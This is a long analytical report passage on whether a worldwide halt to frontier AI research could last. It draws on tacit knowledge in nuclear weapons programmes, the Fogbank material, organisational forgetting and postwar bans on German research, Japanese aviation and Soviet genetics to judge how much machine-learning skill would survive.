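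Giving outsiders confidential access to unpublished work can preserve some scrutiny of it. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report had less evidence for questioning the company's judgement. A halt would need many more outside evaluators with this kind of access, and each one would add to the risk of leaks.

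Without such access, the public depends on what companies choose to release. Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. But according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how developers built and tested a model. A simplified six-page version appeared three weeks later.

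Safety research would suffer too. Researchers outside the leading companies need to know how models work to find their faults, and a company can adopt another's safety method only if it hears about it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that publication can help other researchers fix a danger that comes from a defect in the technology rather than from an attacker. Alignment is largely a problem of this kind. Sharing results among approved researchers would avoid some of the loss, though the bird flu papers showed how hard it is to set up such a system quickly.

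Anyone with the power to block papers may also use it for other purposes. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing its own models performing poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Officials under a halt could suppress a study that exposed an inspection failure or a danger in their own government's AI system.

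A judge with access to secret material could review each refusal, and orders could expire unless officials justified renewing them. Expiry would offer limited protection if officials renewed orders as readily as American agencies renew patent secrecy orders. But a rule that released every paper after a few years would also release methods that were still dangerous.

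## Does hands-on skill disappear when practice stops?

Publication controls apply only to what people write down. A halt would also stop people from practising, and if their unwritten skill faded, the halt might become easier to enforce over time. The best evidence comes from nuclear weapons, because sociologists have studied whether people could forget how to make them. Some skills seem to fade within a few years, but determined governments have usually relearned or recreated what they lacked.

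### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who worked in Britain, developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, summing it up as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by Dennis, explains that Polanyi had a political purpose, which was to oppose some British scientists who wanted the government to plan research. He argued that no state could possess the personal knowledge that research depends on. Authorities enforcing a halt would have a similar problem, since they could seize a laboratory's papers without learning everything its staff knew how to do.

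In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) showed how much this knowledge can matter by following the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it two years later. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories that had helped the technique reach Britain.

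Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Every successful laboratory had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or taken on somebody from it. Even visits were often not enough. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins described how builders who had seen a working laser used a complicated metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Those who had only the circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which required a longer lead and stopped the laser from working.

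The experts did not always know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory tried to follow this advice and found the machining impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

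Some of the missing knowledge was withheld rather than tacit. The laboratories were competing, so they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. One scientist said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, and companies began selling the laser. Collins also accepted that somebody could reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version.

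Measurements of sapphire took much longer to spread. Physicists in Moscow reported that vibrations in their sapphire crystals died away extremely slowly, which would make the material useful for detecting gravitational waves. According to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), about twenty years passed before others repeated the result. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) describes one difficulty. The Russians hung the crystals from fine threads, and a translated paper mentioned a fatty film on the threads without saying where it came from. One of the Russians would sometimes grease the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

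Once someone notices a detail like this, anyone can write it down. People can also build skill into equipment. Dennis's example is PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. So someone who reads a description of PCR today needs much less tacit knowledge than its first users did.

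### The case for uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that making nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, which dies with the people who have it unless they pass it on. They challenged the common assumption that nobody can uninvent these weapons because the physics will always be in textbooks. By uninvention, they meant that nobody living has the tacit knowledge to make a technology, so people would have to reinvent it. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the full argument in *Knowing Machines*.

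When the Manhattan Project opened its Los Alamos laboratory in 1943, physicists already understood the basic idea of a bomb and could roughly calculate its power. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told Edward Teller that once they had enough plutonium, the rest would be easy. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

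Much of the extra work was practical. The staff had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, make crucibles for molten plutonium, and set off an explosive shell at every point almost simultaneously. They also lacked some explicit knowledge. In 1944, for example, they discovered that reactor-made plutonium released too many stray neutrons for their planned design. Still, the textbook physics of 1943 was far from enough to build a working bomb.

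MacKenzie and Spinardi then interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, mostly American, about what designers knew. By the 1980s designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said these only approximated what happened in an explosion. They called a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the energy a test released. They decided when to trust a program using what they called judgement, which they learned by working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results.

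According to the interviewees, new weapon designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had about 50 to 70 experienced designers. One tried to write a classified textbook of everything he knew but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Manufacturing also required designers' judgement. Those at the Livermore laboratory in California assessed 150 to 200 reports a month on each weapon system, many of them about scratched or nicked parts, and decided whether the defects mattered.

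These witnesses had an interest in the outcome. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the importance of judgement was one of their arguments. But the few who supported a ban agreed that judgement mattered. So did computer specialists, who might have preferred to say that their programs were enough.

The last part of the case is how the bomb spread. If written knowledge were enough, countries that started later should have built it faster, especially if they had someone else's design.

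| Country | Years from start to first test | Tried to copy an earlier design? | Much contact with an earlier team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 (1942–45) | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 4 (1945–49) | Yes | No |
| Britain | 5 (1947–52) | Yes | Yes |
| France | 5 (1955–60) | No evidence of it | No |
| China | About 9 (about 1955–64) | No | No |

The British case is the most revealing, because Britain had people as well as documents. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. They knew what the bomb should contain, but often not how to make the parts. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not dissolve or react with. The team never found a way to cast the explosives to exactly the right shape, and filled the gaps with PVC tape. Planners in 1944 had envisaged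 fewer than 400 staff for Britain's atomic research, but by early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, with over 1,000 working on weapons.

Pakistan also reportedly had a proven bomb design, which American officials said came from China, yet it took several years to master the explosive system. Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and a press suitable for shaping explosives, but had no settled design when the Gulf War ended its programme in 1991. A shortage of skilled people held it back, although an Israeli air raid had also destroyed a reactor in 1981.

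Even within the United States, having the documents did not guarantee a working bomb. The government opened Livermore in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, with full access to Los Alamos's data. Livermore's first two bombs, tested in 1953, failed so badly that one left its test tower standing. Its first success came in March 1955. The case is an imperfect test, because Livermore had deliberately used an untried material instead of copying Los Alamos.

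MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for long enough, "say, two generations", the tacit knowledge might vanish. People could still make the weapons again, but copying old diagrams would not be enough, and in an important sense they would have to reinvent them.

### How strong is the argument?

The times in the table do not measure tacit knowledge directly, because they include making the plutonium or enriched uranium, which was usually the largest part of the work. Nobody knows how long design alone would have taken a country that already had the material. China was also much poorer than the United States, and the British project had to compete with other parts of the government for skilled staff.

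The first test in each overseas programme also seems to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their view. New teams could evidently acquire the necessary skill without learning it from an earlier team. Most needed years and large staffs, which is why MacKenzie and Spinardi call the process reinvention.

Hydrogen bombs fit the argument less well than atomic bombs do. The Americans took seven years to go from their first atomic test to their first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, while France took eight. The designers also seemed more confident that explicit knowledge was enough for the fusion part of a hydrogen bomb. Tacit knowledge may therefore matter most in the first step and less afterwards, when a country already has experienced people.

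MacKenzie and Spinardi add three qualifications. The most important is that people would still know the bomb was possible. In 1942 nobody could be sure the effort would succeed, so the Americans pursued several approaches at once. The Soviet Union could concentrate on plutonium because it knew a plutonium bomb had worked. China's test in 1964 showed poorer countries that they did not need to be highly industrialised to build a bomb.

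A world that gave up nuclear weapons might also keep some of the skills needed to rebuild them, if it kept other industries that use those skills. The nuclear power industry employs people who can handle plutonium and predict how neutrons behave. Mining companies and makers of anti-tank weapons know how to shape explosions.

The third qualification is that all the well-documented programmes may have been more ambitious than necessary. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that a small group with stolen plutonium could make a crude bomb using kitchen bowls and plastic explosive. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis, which stressed how many kinds of expertise the group would need. MacKenzie and Spinardi say in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that South Africa did take some short cuts.

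Because of these qualifications, MacKenzie and Spinardi do not think lost skill alone could keep the world disarmed. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which would slow a country trying to rearm, perhaps enough for others to detect the attempt before it succeeded. Governments would still have to control plutonium and enriched uranium, and countries would have to believe they were safer without the bomb. Dennis similarly concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop countries from building a first bomb, but will make early failures more likely and the project longer and more expensive.

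### Three young physicists and a public library

The best-known evidence on the other side is the Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore ran from 1964 to 1967. The name comes from the worry that an unknown number of countries, N, would follow the first four nuclear powers. Livermore asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics, to design a nuclear bomb from public information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

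National Security Archive (2025) describes the rules. The design had to produce an explosion large enough to matter militarily. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help, but had to avoid secret information. They still needed security clearances, because their own design would be classified from the moment they created it. Their supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that facial expressions would not give anything away.

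They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, the more difficult of the two types used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They said they could have designed a uranium gun bomb much sooner. After about three person-years of work, they had plans that a machine shop could apparently have followed. Their bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck.

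It is less clear whether the design would have worked. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a senior designer, told the team it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. A State Department notice at the time also called the design workable. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, is more sceptical. Two Livermore reviewers with better computer programs disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers and thought the team had been too confident about the size of the explosion. Censors have removed most of the technical findings, so the Nuclear Museum treats the result as undetermined. Wellerstein accepts that outsiders cannot be sure the design would have failed, but he finds no evidence that it would have succeeded. He suspects that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, much less than the one dropped on Hiroshima.

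The physicists also did not have to build anything. They assumed that their imaginary country already had explosives plants, workshops and a bunker for tests. It would also need plutonium, and a report on the experiment estimated that producing 50 kilograms would take a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, with several hundred staff. Earlier programmes had met many of their practical problems, such as bubbles in the castings, in facilities like these.

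The three physicists were not typical either. Frank said they were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. The three credited their progress partly to knowing that a bomb was possible and to the large literature on explosives and reactors published since 1945. Their work supports the view that able newcomers can recover much of a design from explicit knowledge. It provides little evidence about how quickly they could have turned the design into a working weapon, or about what would happen if the neighbouring fields had also stopped.

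### What happened when testing stopped?

Nuclear weapons designers have twice had to work without tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Former designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that American laboratories came to trust their computer programs more during this time, especially as senior people left. One said that people began to "lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, the laboratories found that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on tritium, the radioactive gas that makes many warheads more powerful, and many weapons were suddenly in doubt.

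Three years was far too short for the designers to forget how to make bombs. But the laboratories mistakenly grew more confident in their predictions while they had no way to check them. This kind of loss is hard to notice, because the people affected still feel like experts. The evidence comes mainly from people who valued testing, but ageing did surprise the laboratories.

The second pause began when the United States ended nuclear testing in 1992. In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future, and many worried about judgement. One expected that too many people would certify new or altered weapons based on little or no data. Another suggested that, if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons.

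The government instead created a programme called stockpile stewardship. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2005) lists its main elements as scientific study of how warheads age, careful inspection, refurbishment, and no new nuclear tests. According to an article in that issue, the programme's first ten years were a success, but the cost and the number of people needed made it doubtful that the country could go on refurbishing old warheads indefinitely.

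By 1995 the number of experienced designers was shrinking fast as people retired and left, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi. But the relevant skill is spread over many specialties besides design, and the new work has probably created some skill as well. Specialists who study ageing warheads or run detailed simulations may learn things their predecessors did not need to know.

This spread of skill makes sudden uninvention less plausible. If one specialty weakens, people in others may notice and compensate, and a new generation may become expert in a somewhat different task. But it does not contradict the claim about a gap of two generations, because the laboratories have stayed open and designers have kept working with real warheads, so no such gap has occurred. Skill in maintaining an old weapon also may not be enough to create a new one, and only a test would show for certain. Los Alamos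 still takes the danger of losing knowledge seriously, and devoted an issue of its magazine to how to preserve knowledge, protect it and teach it to new staff (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

### Fogbank

The clearest case of lost manufacturing knowledge is a material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76 warhead on submarine-launched Trident missiles. Its composition and purpose are secret, though some experts think it is a foam that sits between the fission and fusion parts of the bomb. American workers made it in the 1980s, and then the government closed the plant.

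In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, decided to make Fogbank again, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. By then it had lost almost all its knowledge of the process. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that this was because the agency "had kept few records of the process" and almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, according to a 2009 Fox News article.

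Engineers thought they had a workable method in March 2007, but the material had problems in its final tests. That September the agency made Fogbank one of its top priorities. It needed another year and $69 million to find a process that worked, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The Navy received the first refurbished warhead seven months later, almost a decade after the refurbishment programme began.

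An article in a Los Alamos journal later explained part of the difficulty. The original process had relied on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and modern purification removed it. Nobody in the 1980s had realised that the process depended on the impurity, so the retired workers could not have passed this on. If the plant had stayed open, its staff would probably have noticed that the product changed when they began using purer ingredients.

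People have drawn different lessons from Fogbank. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency said that retirements had complicated the work, but called the problems normal for starting to make a complex material. It considers the new Fogbank at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points out that supporters of new warheads had cited the loss to argue that old ones would become impossible to maintain. The campaign group thought the agency only had to give production more emphasis.

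The recovery shows that money and attention can restore a lost process. But the agency had a working weapons industry and warheads containing the original material, which somebody starting again after a long ban would not have. Even so, it took about eight years from the decision to reach a working process for a single component that the country had made before.

### When factories forget

Economists have found the same effect in ordinary manufacturing, where they call it organisational forgetting. Workers usually need less time per unit as a factory makes more of a product. In a 2000 study of Lockheed's L-1011 passenger jet, the economist Lanier Benkard found that the company's experience lost value over time, so the labour needed for each plane could rise again when production slowed.

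In a simple version of such a model, the labour needed for each unit is A × E^(−b). Here A is the labour needed for the first unit, E is the experience that the factory still has, and b measures how fast it learns. If each doubling of experience cuts labour by a fifth, b is about 0.32. Suppose production stops and a fraction d of the experience disappears each year. After t years, E has fallen to (1 − d)^t of its old level. These rates are invented to show how the model works:

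| Experience lost each year | Labour per unit after 5 idle years | Labour per unit after 20 idle years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times the old level | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.4 times | 4.2 times |

In the model, a factory that loses nearly all its experience therefore becomes slow and expensive, but it can still make the product. Its labour per unit cannot rise above the level at which it started. The model cannot represent a case like Fogbank, where the first attempts fail completely. Estimates from a factory that is still working may also understate the effect of everybody leaving.

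### What fades, what lasts and how long it takes

Team coordination probably fades first, because a team can break up within months. Its members may each remain skilled, but they no longer know whom to ask, whose warnings to trust or who will catch their mistakes. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their judgement was partly collective, since senior colleagues reviewed every design before production. But the evidence on timing is indirect, because studies of production measure a factory's output rather than the working relationships within it.

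Unrecorded details of a process can disappear within ten or twenty years, as they did with Fogbank. The danger is greatest when the process stops, the staff retire and suppliers change their materials at about the same time. Better records help, but only with details that somebody has noticed. Video can capture more than a written method, and some scientific journals already use it for this purpose.

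A specialist's judgement can last for the rest of their working life, though it may become less reliable without new results to check it against. If specialists were 40 on average when practice stopped, most would retire within about 25 years, and few would still be active after 40 years. They could teach during that time, so some of their skill might pass to another generation through informal apprenticeship. MacKenzie and Spinardi's estimate of two generations therefore seems reasonable, but there has been no clean test of it with any modern technology.

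Explicit knowledge lasts as long as people keep copies and can understand them. So does the knowledge that a successful technology is possible, which is one of the hardest things to forget about it. Machines also preserve some skill, and people in neighbouring fields keep practising some of the remaining skills.

If a whole generation of experts disappeared, their successors would therefore start well ahead of the original inventors in some ways and at the same point in others. Modern archaeologists have relearned how to make Stone Age flint tools, although nobody can be sure they use the same techniques. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each took between four and about nine years to build an atomic bomb, including time to make the fissile material. India took about ten years and Israel perhaps eleven, while Iraq had still not succeeded after about fifteen. A similar delay might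 give inspectors time to discover a secret project, but it would be short compared with a halt meant to last decades.

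## What became of specialists who were barred from their field?

Some specialists have been barred from their entire field, whereas nuclear weapons designers lost only the ability to run tests. After the Second World War, the Allies banned much military research in Germany and all aviation in Japan, and the Soviet leadership banned genetics in 1948. Many of the specialists affected took up related work or moved abroad. When the bans ended seven to sixteen years later, enough of them were still active to restart their fields.

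### Germany under Law No. 25

In 1943 General Groves set up the Alsos Mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists that followed the advancing Allied armies to find Germany's nuclear physicists and learn how close the country was to a bomb. Papers the team found in Strasbourg in November 1944 showed that the German project was far behind. In 1945 the team seized uranium and heavy water and captured most of the leading physicists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn. The British held ten of them in a country house for six months, listened to them through hidden microphones, and then sent them home.

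Four occupying powers now governed Germany, and they made laws together through the Allied Control Council. The Allied Control Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946), usually known as Law No. 25, had different rules for applied research and for fundamental research, meaning exploratory work in search of new knowledge:

| Kind of research | Rule |
|---|---|
| Applied, on military subjects or a list that included nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rockets, jet engines, ships, radar and electronic coding | Banned |
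| Applied, on a second list that included radio, non-medical radioactivity and synthetic rubber | Written permission needed |
| Applied, on anything else | Notice needed before starting |
| Fundamental, on subjects in the first list | Notice needed before starting |
| Fundamental, but mainly military, or needing large or special installations that would be valuable for military research | Banned |

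The two lists correspond roughly to prohibited and controlled research in the draft AI treaty. The rule on installations let a physicist continue with theory but not build a large machine for experiments. A limit on computing similarly allows small experiments but not large training runs. Separating fundamental from applied work would achieve less in machine learning, where programmers can often use a new method as soon as somebody discovers it.

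Only authorised establishments could do research, and their scientific and technical staff had to register with the military commander of their zone. The Allied Control Council required each establishment to send in a technical report every four months, with enough data for a competent person to check the results. Each establishment also had to list every problem it had studied, along with its possible uses, its source of money and the person in charge. Commanders could send inspectors. Violators faced prison or hard labour, and the Council allowed the death penalty in serious cases. But past work on weapons was not in itself a reason to dismiss or punish anyone, so scientists had less reason to hide what they knew.

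The reports were also useful as intelligence. The CIA's *Research Establishments* offers to lend readers a complete set from the American zone, covering 1946 to 1948.

### Operation Paperclip

The occupying governments wanted to use the skills they had banned in Germany. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the V-2 rocket, arrived in the United States in September 1945 under a secret army programme, later named Operation Paperclip. About 120 of his colleagues joined him in Texas. By the end of the 1950s, the programme had brought in about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists, partly to deny their skills to the Soviet Union. Its rules excluded committed Nazis, but officials played down some people's records to get them in.

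The Soviet Union took specialists too, many of them by force. In October 1946 its troops moved more than 2,000 of them east in a single operation. Others had already gone to work on the Soviet bomb. According to Encyclopedia.pub, a large group worked under the chemist Nikolaus Riehl at a plant in Elektrostal, near Moscow, where they helped produce uranium metal.

Research on rocket propulsion was banned in Germany, but von Braun's team continued it in the United States. The team built the rocket that launched the first American satellite in 1958, and later the one that took astronauts to the Moon. Kurt Tank, a leading designer of fighter aircraft, took a group of colleagues to Argentina and then worked in India. Law No. 25 stopped these people from doing this work in Germany, but it probably helped spread their skills to other countries.

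The controls on those who stayed loosened gradually. Under the occupation statute of 1949 (Federal Register, 1949), the Western Allies still reserved powers over civil aviation and research related to disarmament. They gave up the remaining controls in May 1955, when West Germany became sovereign and promised not to make nuclear weapons. By then, applied nuclear physics had been closed to German scientists for about nine years. An American company supplied West Germany's first research reactor, which started up near Munich in 1957. A reactor of German design followed at Karlsruhe in 1961.

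### Japan's aircraft engineers

The Allied occupiers of Japan closed its aviation industry under General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP). SCAP's *Commercial and Civil Aviation* (1945) gave the Japanese government six weeks to dissolve every civil aviation organisation, and four weeks to hand over a register of their engineers, researchers, pilots and instructors. After that, nobody could own an aircraft or an engine, or teach or research aerodynamics. SCAP later reworded these clauses, but research, design and manufacture remained illegal for seven years, according to Japan Aerospace's *The history of aerospace in Japan*. Another SCAP order, *Annual Report of Research*, let Allied inspectors enter nearly all Japanese laboratories at any time.

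The Americans took more interest in Japanese research than in hiring the researchers. *Take the Engines, Leave the Engineers* (Wijeyeratne, 2025) describes technical missions that hurried to research sites to look for ideas the United States could use. Aircraft engineers could not or would not emigrate, for cultural, financial and other reasons, according to Physics Today's *From planes to trains* (2015), which summarises a book by the historian Takashi Nishiyama. They had to find other work in Japan.

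Many barred specialists in occupied Japan found work on the railways. Koyama (2002), in *From the old military technology in Japan to the railway technology*, reports that the staff of the railways' research institute grew from 385 to 1,162 in 1945. That year the railways hired 124 people who had graduated in earlier years, and 82 of them came from the army, the navy or the Central Aviation Research Institute. This was an early case of redirection (the movement of specialists into permitted work), though the occupiers do not seem to have planned it.

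Tadashi Matsudaira had reduced flutter in the navy's Zero fighter. Flutter occurs when air flowing past a wing or tail feeds a vibration until it grows out of control. Fast trains have a similar problem, called hunting. Railway wheels are slightly conical, so an axle that drifts to one side steers itself back, overshoots and begins to sway. Above a certain speed the swaying grows instead of dying away. Matsudaira studied hunting as another vibration that feeds itself and worked out how it led to derailments.

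Tadanao Miki, who had kept down the weight of a navy bomber, argued that fast trains needed aerodynamic study as well. Wind-tunnel tests of their shape began in 1953. In 1957 a light, streamlined train set a narrow-gauge world speed record of 145 km/h, and in 1964 the Shinkansen, or bullet train, entered service at 200 km/h. Its traction motors came from a laboratory whose head had worked on a wind-tunnel motor during the war. Former army engineers led the work on overhead wires and signals.

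Koyama gives the newcomers only part of the credit. The basic specifications dated from a 1938 plan, and a career railwayman led the research on rails and track. But railway engineering had relied mainly on experiment, and the former military engineers brought theoretical analysis, which transferred well because the same mathematics applied to trains and aircraft. Knowledge specific to aircraft, such as how to build an engine, would have been harder to maintain.

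Others went into the car industry. Tatsuo Hasegawa, who had designed a high-altitude fighter, later led the development of the first Toyota Corolla. Hideo Itokawa, who had designed one of the army's most successful fighters, turned to acoustics, studied violins and built medical instruments. *The End of the War and the San Francisco Peace Accord*, published by the Japanese space agency JAXA, quotes his description of the loss: "I felt my very existence had become zero."

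### What Japan had missed by 1952

During the ban, aviation moved from propellers to jets. Japan had made only one successful jet flight before it surrendered. By the time the ban ended in 1952, American and Soviet jets were fighting over Korea and a British jet airliner was carrying passengers. Japanese engineers were about one generation of engines behind, and their factories had closed or switched to other products.

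Former aeronautical engineers quickly returned to jet research, according to JAXA, though Itokawa started a rocket group instead. The industry restarted by repairing American military aircraft, then built American fighters under licence, beginning with the F-86. A Japanese-designed jet trainer flew in 1958 and an airliner in 1962. It therefore took about six years to design and fly a small jet, and ten to produce an airliner, with a great deal of American help.

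Japan's aircraft industry never regained its wartime size. In *How to Succeed without Really Flying*, Friedman and Samuels (1993) describe it as small but thriving four decades after the ban. They do not regard its size as a failure, because Japanese companies also valued aircraft work for what it taught them about making other products. The ban may have contributed to its small size, but so did Japan's limited military spending and its decision not to export military equipment.

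### Soviet genetics

Genetics was strong in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, when foreign researchers came to work there. The field's chief opponent was Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes existed and promised quick increases in harvests. Police arrested the leading plant geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he died in prison. But universities continued to teach genetics until August 1948, when Lysenko announced at a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party had approved his doctrine.

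The authorities enforced the ban mainly by dismissing people. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) cites a count of 127 teachers dismissed that autumn, including 66 professors. In all, several thousand people lost their jobs, rank or leadership positions. Officials also had textbooks and mutant strains destroyed. Most of the scientists who had defended genetics at the meeting publicly recanted. Iosif Rapoport refused, and could not return to science for about ten years.

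Borinskaya and colleagues conclude that leading breeders continued to rely on Vavilov's ideas while pretending to follow Lysenko. Pavel Luk'yanenko, for example, had bred a rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods but told the 1948 meeting that the work followed Lysenko's school. Practical skill can therefore survive a ban if its results look the same as those of permitted work.

Other geneticists lost touch with the subject. According to Science First Hand's *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia*, a memoir by an early member of a new genetics institute, one ran a state farm and another played the piano for a living. Nikolai Dubinin, the informal leader of the field, worked at a forestry institute. Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, who had spent years in Germany, was already a prisoner. Nuremberg Media's *Testimony on Soviet Scientist Timofeev Ressovskys Work in the Reich* (2021) describes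 how he was moved to a secret site in the Urals to work on radiation safety because the nuclear programme needed his knowledge.

### Shelter among the physicists

Nuclear physicists had more freedom than biologists because the state needed bombs. They also needed to know how radiation affected heredity, and after Stalin's death in 1953 they used this need to justify bringing geneticists back. About 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear programme, signed a letter against Lysenko in 1955. In *Against the Lysenkoites' Hegemony*, the historian Hiroshi Ichikawa used the Academy of Sciences' archives to show that five prominent physicists tried to delay the election of the Academy's president in 1956, objecting that the geneticist Dubinin still had no genetics institute.

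In March 1957 the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa told the Academy's leaders that biologists would decide the outcome of a future war. In June they approved an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, with Dubinin as its director. The head of the Academy's Siberian branch put the less familiar word "cytology" (the study of cells) first in the name to attract less attention. The institute had 112 staff when a party commission full of Lysenko's supporters arrived in January 1959. Dubinin soon lost the directorship under political pressure, but the institute survived.

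The revival began nine years after the ban, while Lysenko still had the support of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Teaching took longer to recover. Lectures on genetics resumed at Leningrad State University in 1955, but the first new textbook did not appear until 1963. Genetics returned to the general curriculum only after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, sixteen years after the ban, and Lysenko's followers still ran many agricultural colleges and trained students after that.

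By then Soviet biologists had missed the beginnings of molecular biology. In 1957 a leading biophysicist told the Academy that the country was far behind in studying the molecular structure of living tissue. This was partly due to lost skill, but laboratories also lacked good instruments, and safety inspectors had closed many laboratories because they lacked protective equipment. Older methods recovered faster. Dubinin wrote that by 1961 the new institute had bred a sugar beet that raised yields by 15%, and one of Vavilov's former colleagues helped breed a successful wheat there.

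### Catching up with a field that kept moving

All three fields continued to advance abroad, and the returning specialists drew on that progress. German engineers could buy a working reactor, and Japanese companies could get both designs and tacit knowledge from American manufacturers that were making jets every day. Soviet biologists could read about the structure of DNA, which scientists abroad had discovered while the Soviet biologists were shut out of their field.

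After a worldwide halt, there would be no working frontier laboratory to visit and no recent design to license. People restarting the work would have to rely on old papers and code, and on any specialists or AI systems that had kept the skill. But they would have less new technology to learn than Japan, which had to master jets it had never manufactured. The AI frontier would be roughly where the halt had left it, so they would first be rebuilding what somebody had already built. It is unclear whether this advantage would outweigh the lack of working laboratories and recent designs, so the recovery times in these cases are a poor guide to how long AI research would take to recover.

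A worldwide halt would also leave specialists fewer countries to work in. Von Braun and Tank were able to continue their work because other governments wanted them, and a country outside an AI agreement could recruit researchers in the same way. If every capable country took part, researchers would have to change fields, as most Japanese aircraft engineers did, or work in secret.

Progress abroad was also an argument for ending the Soviet ban. Kapitsa could point out that the country was falling behind in research it might need in a war. If AI stopped everywhere, nobody could point to a country that was ahead, so pressure to resume might be weaker. But rumours of a secret project could create much the same pressure as real progress abroad.

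These bans were also short enough for the same people to return. Dubinin was 41 when the Soviet Union banned genetics and 50 when he got his institute. After a ban of forty years he would have been 81, and the revival would have depended on people who had never worked in the field.

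## How much of machine learning skill would survive a halt, in people and in AI systems?

An AI halt would leave specialists more room to practise than Japan's aviation ban did. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves small training runs unmonitored, so people could keep up any skill that needs only a few chips. They would lose practice at very large runs, where the benefits of some of the most valuable improvements become clear. Skill could also survive in AI systems, because they already do part of the work of AI researchers and anyone who has downloaded one can keep it indefinitely.

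### What frontier researchers know how to do

Researchers at a leading company have more ideas than they can test, so much of their skill lies in choosing experiments and working out what the results mean. Papers are a poor record of this skill. Barnett (2025) points out in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that published experiments leave out failures and early exploration. Combining ideas also takes judgement. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of well-known improvements, including the transformer, for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the separate effects of these improvements had multiplied, they would have cut the computing needed by a factor of 21.7, but together they cut it by a factor of only 7.9.

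Predicting what will work at scale relies partly on a written method. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they want. Meta's 2024 technical report on its Llama 3 models describes using runs of up to 10^22 FLOP to plan one of 3.8 × 10^25. But these curves, called scaling laws, can mislead even experts. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a scaling law that gave too little weight to training data, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues note that later studies traced the error partly to the small size of the original models. Researchers limited to small runs would risk more such mistakes and have no large run to correct them.

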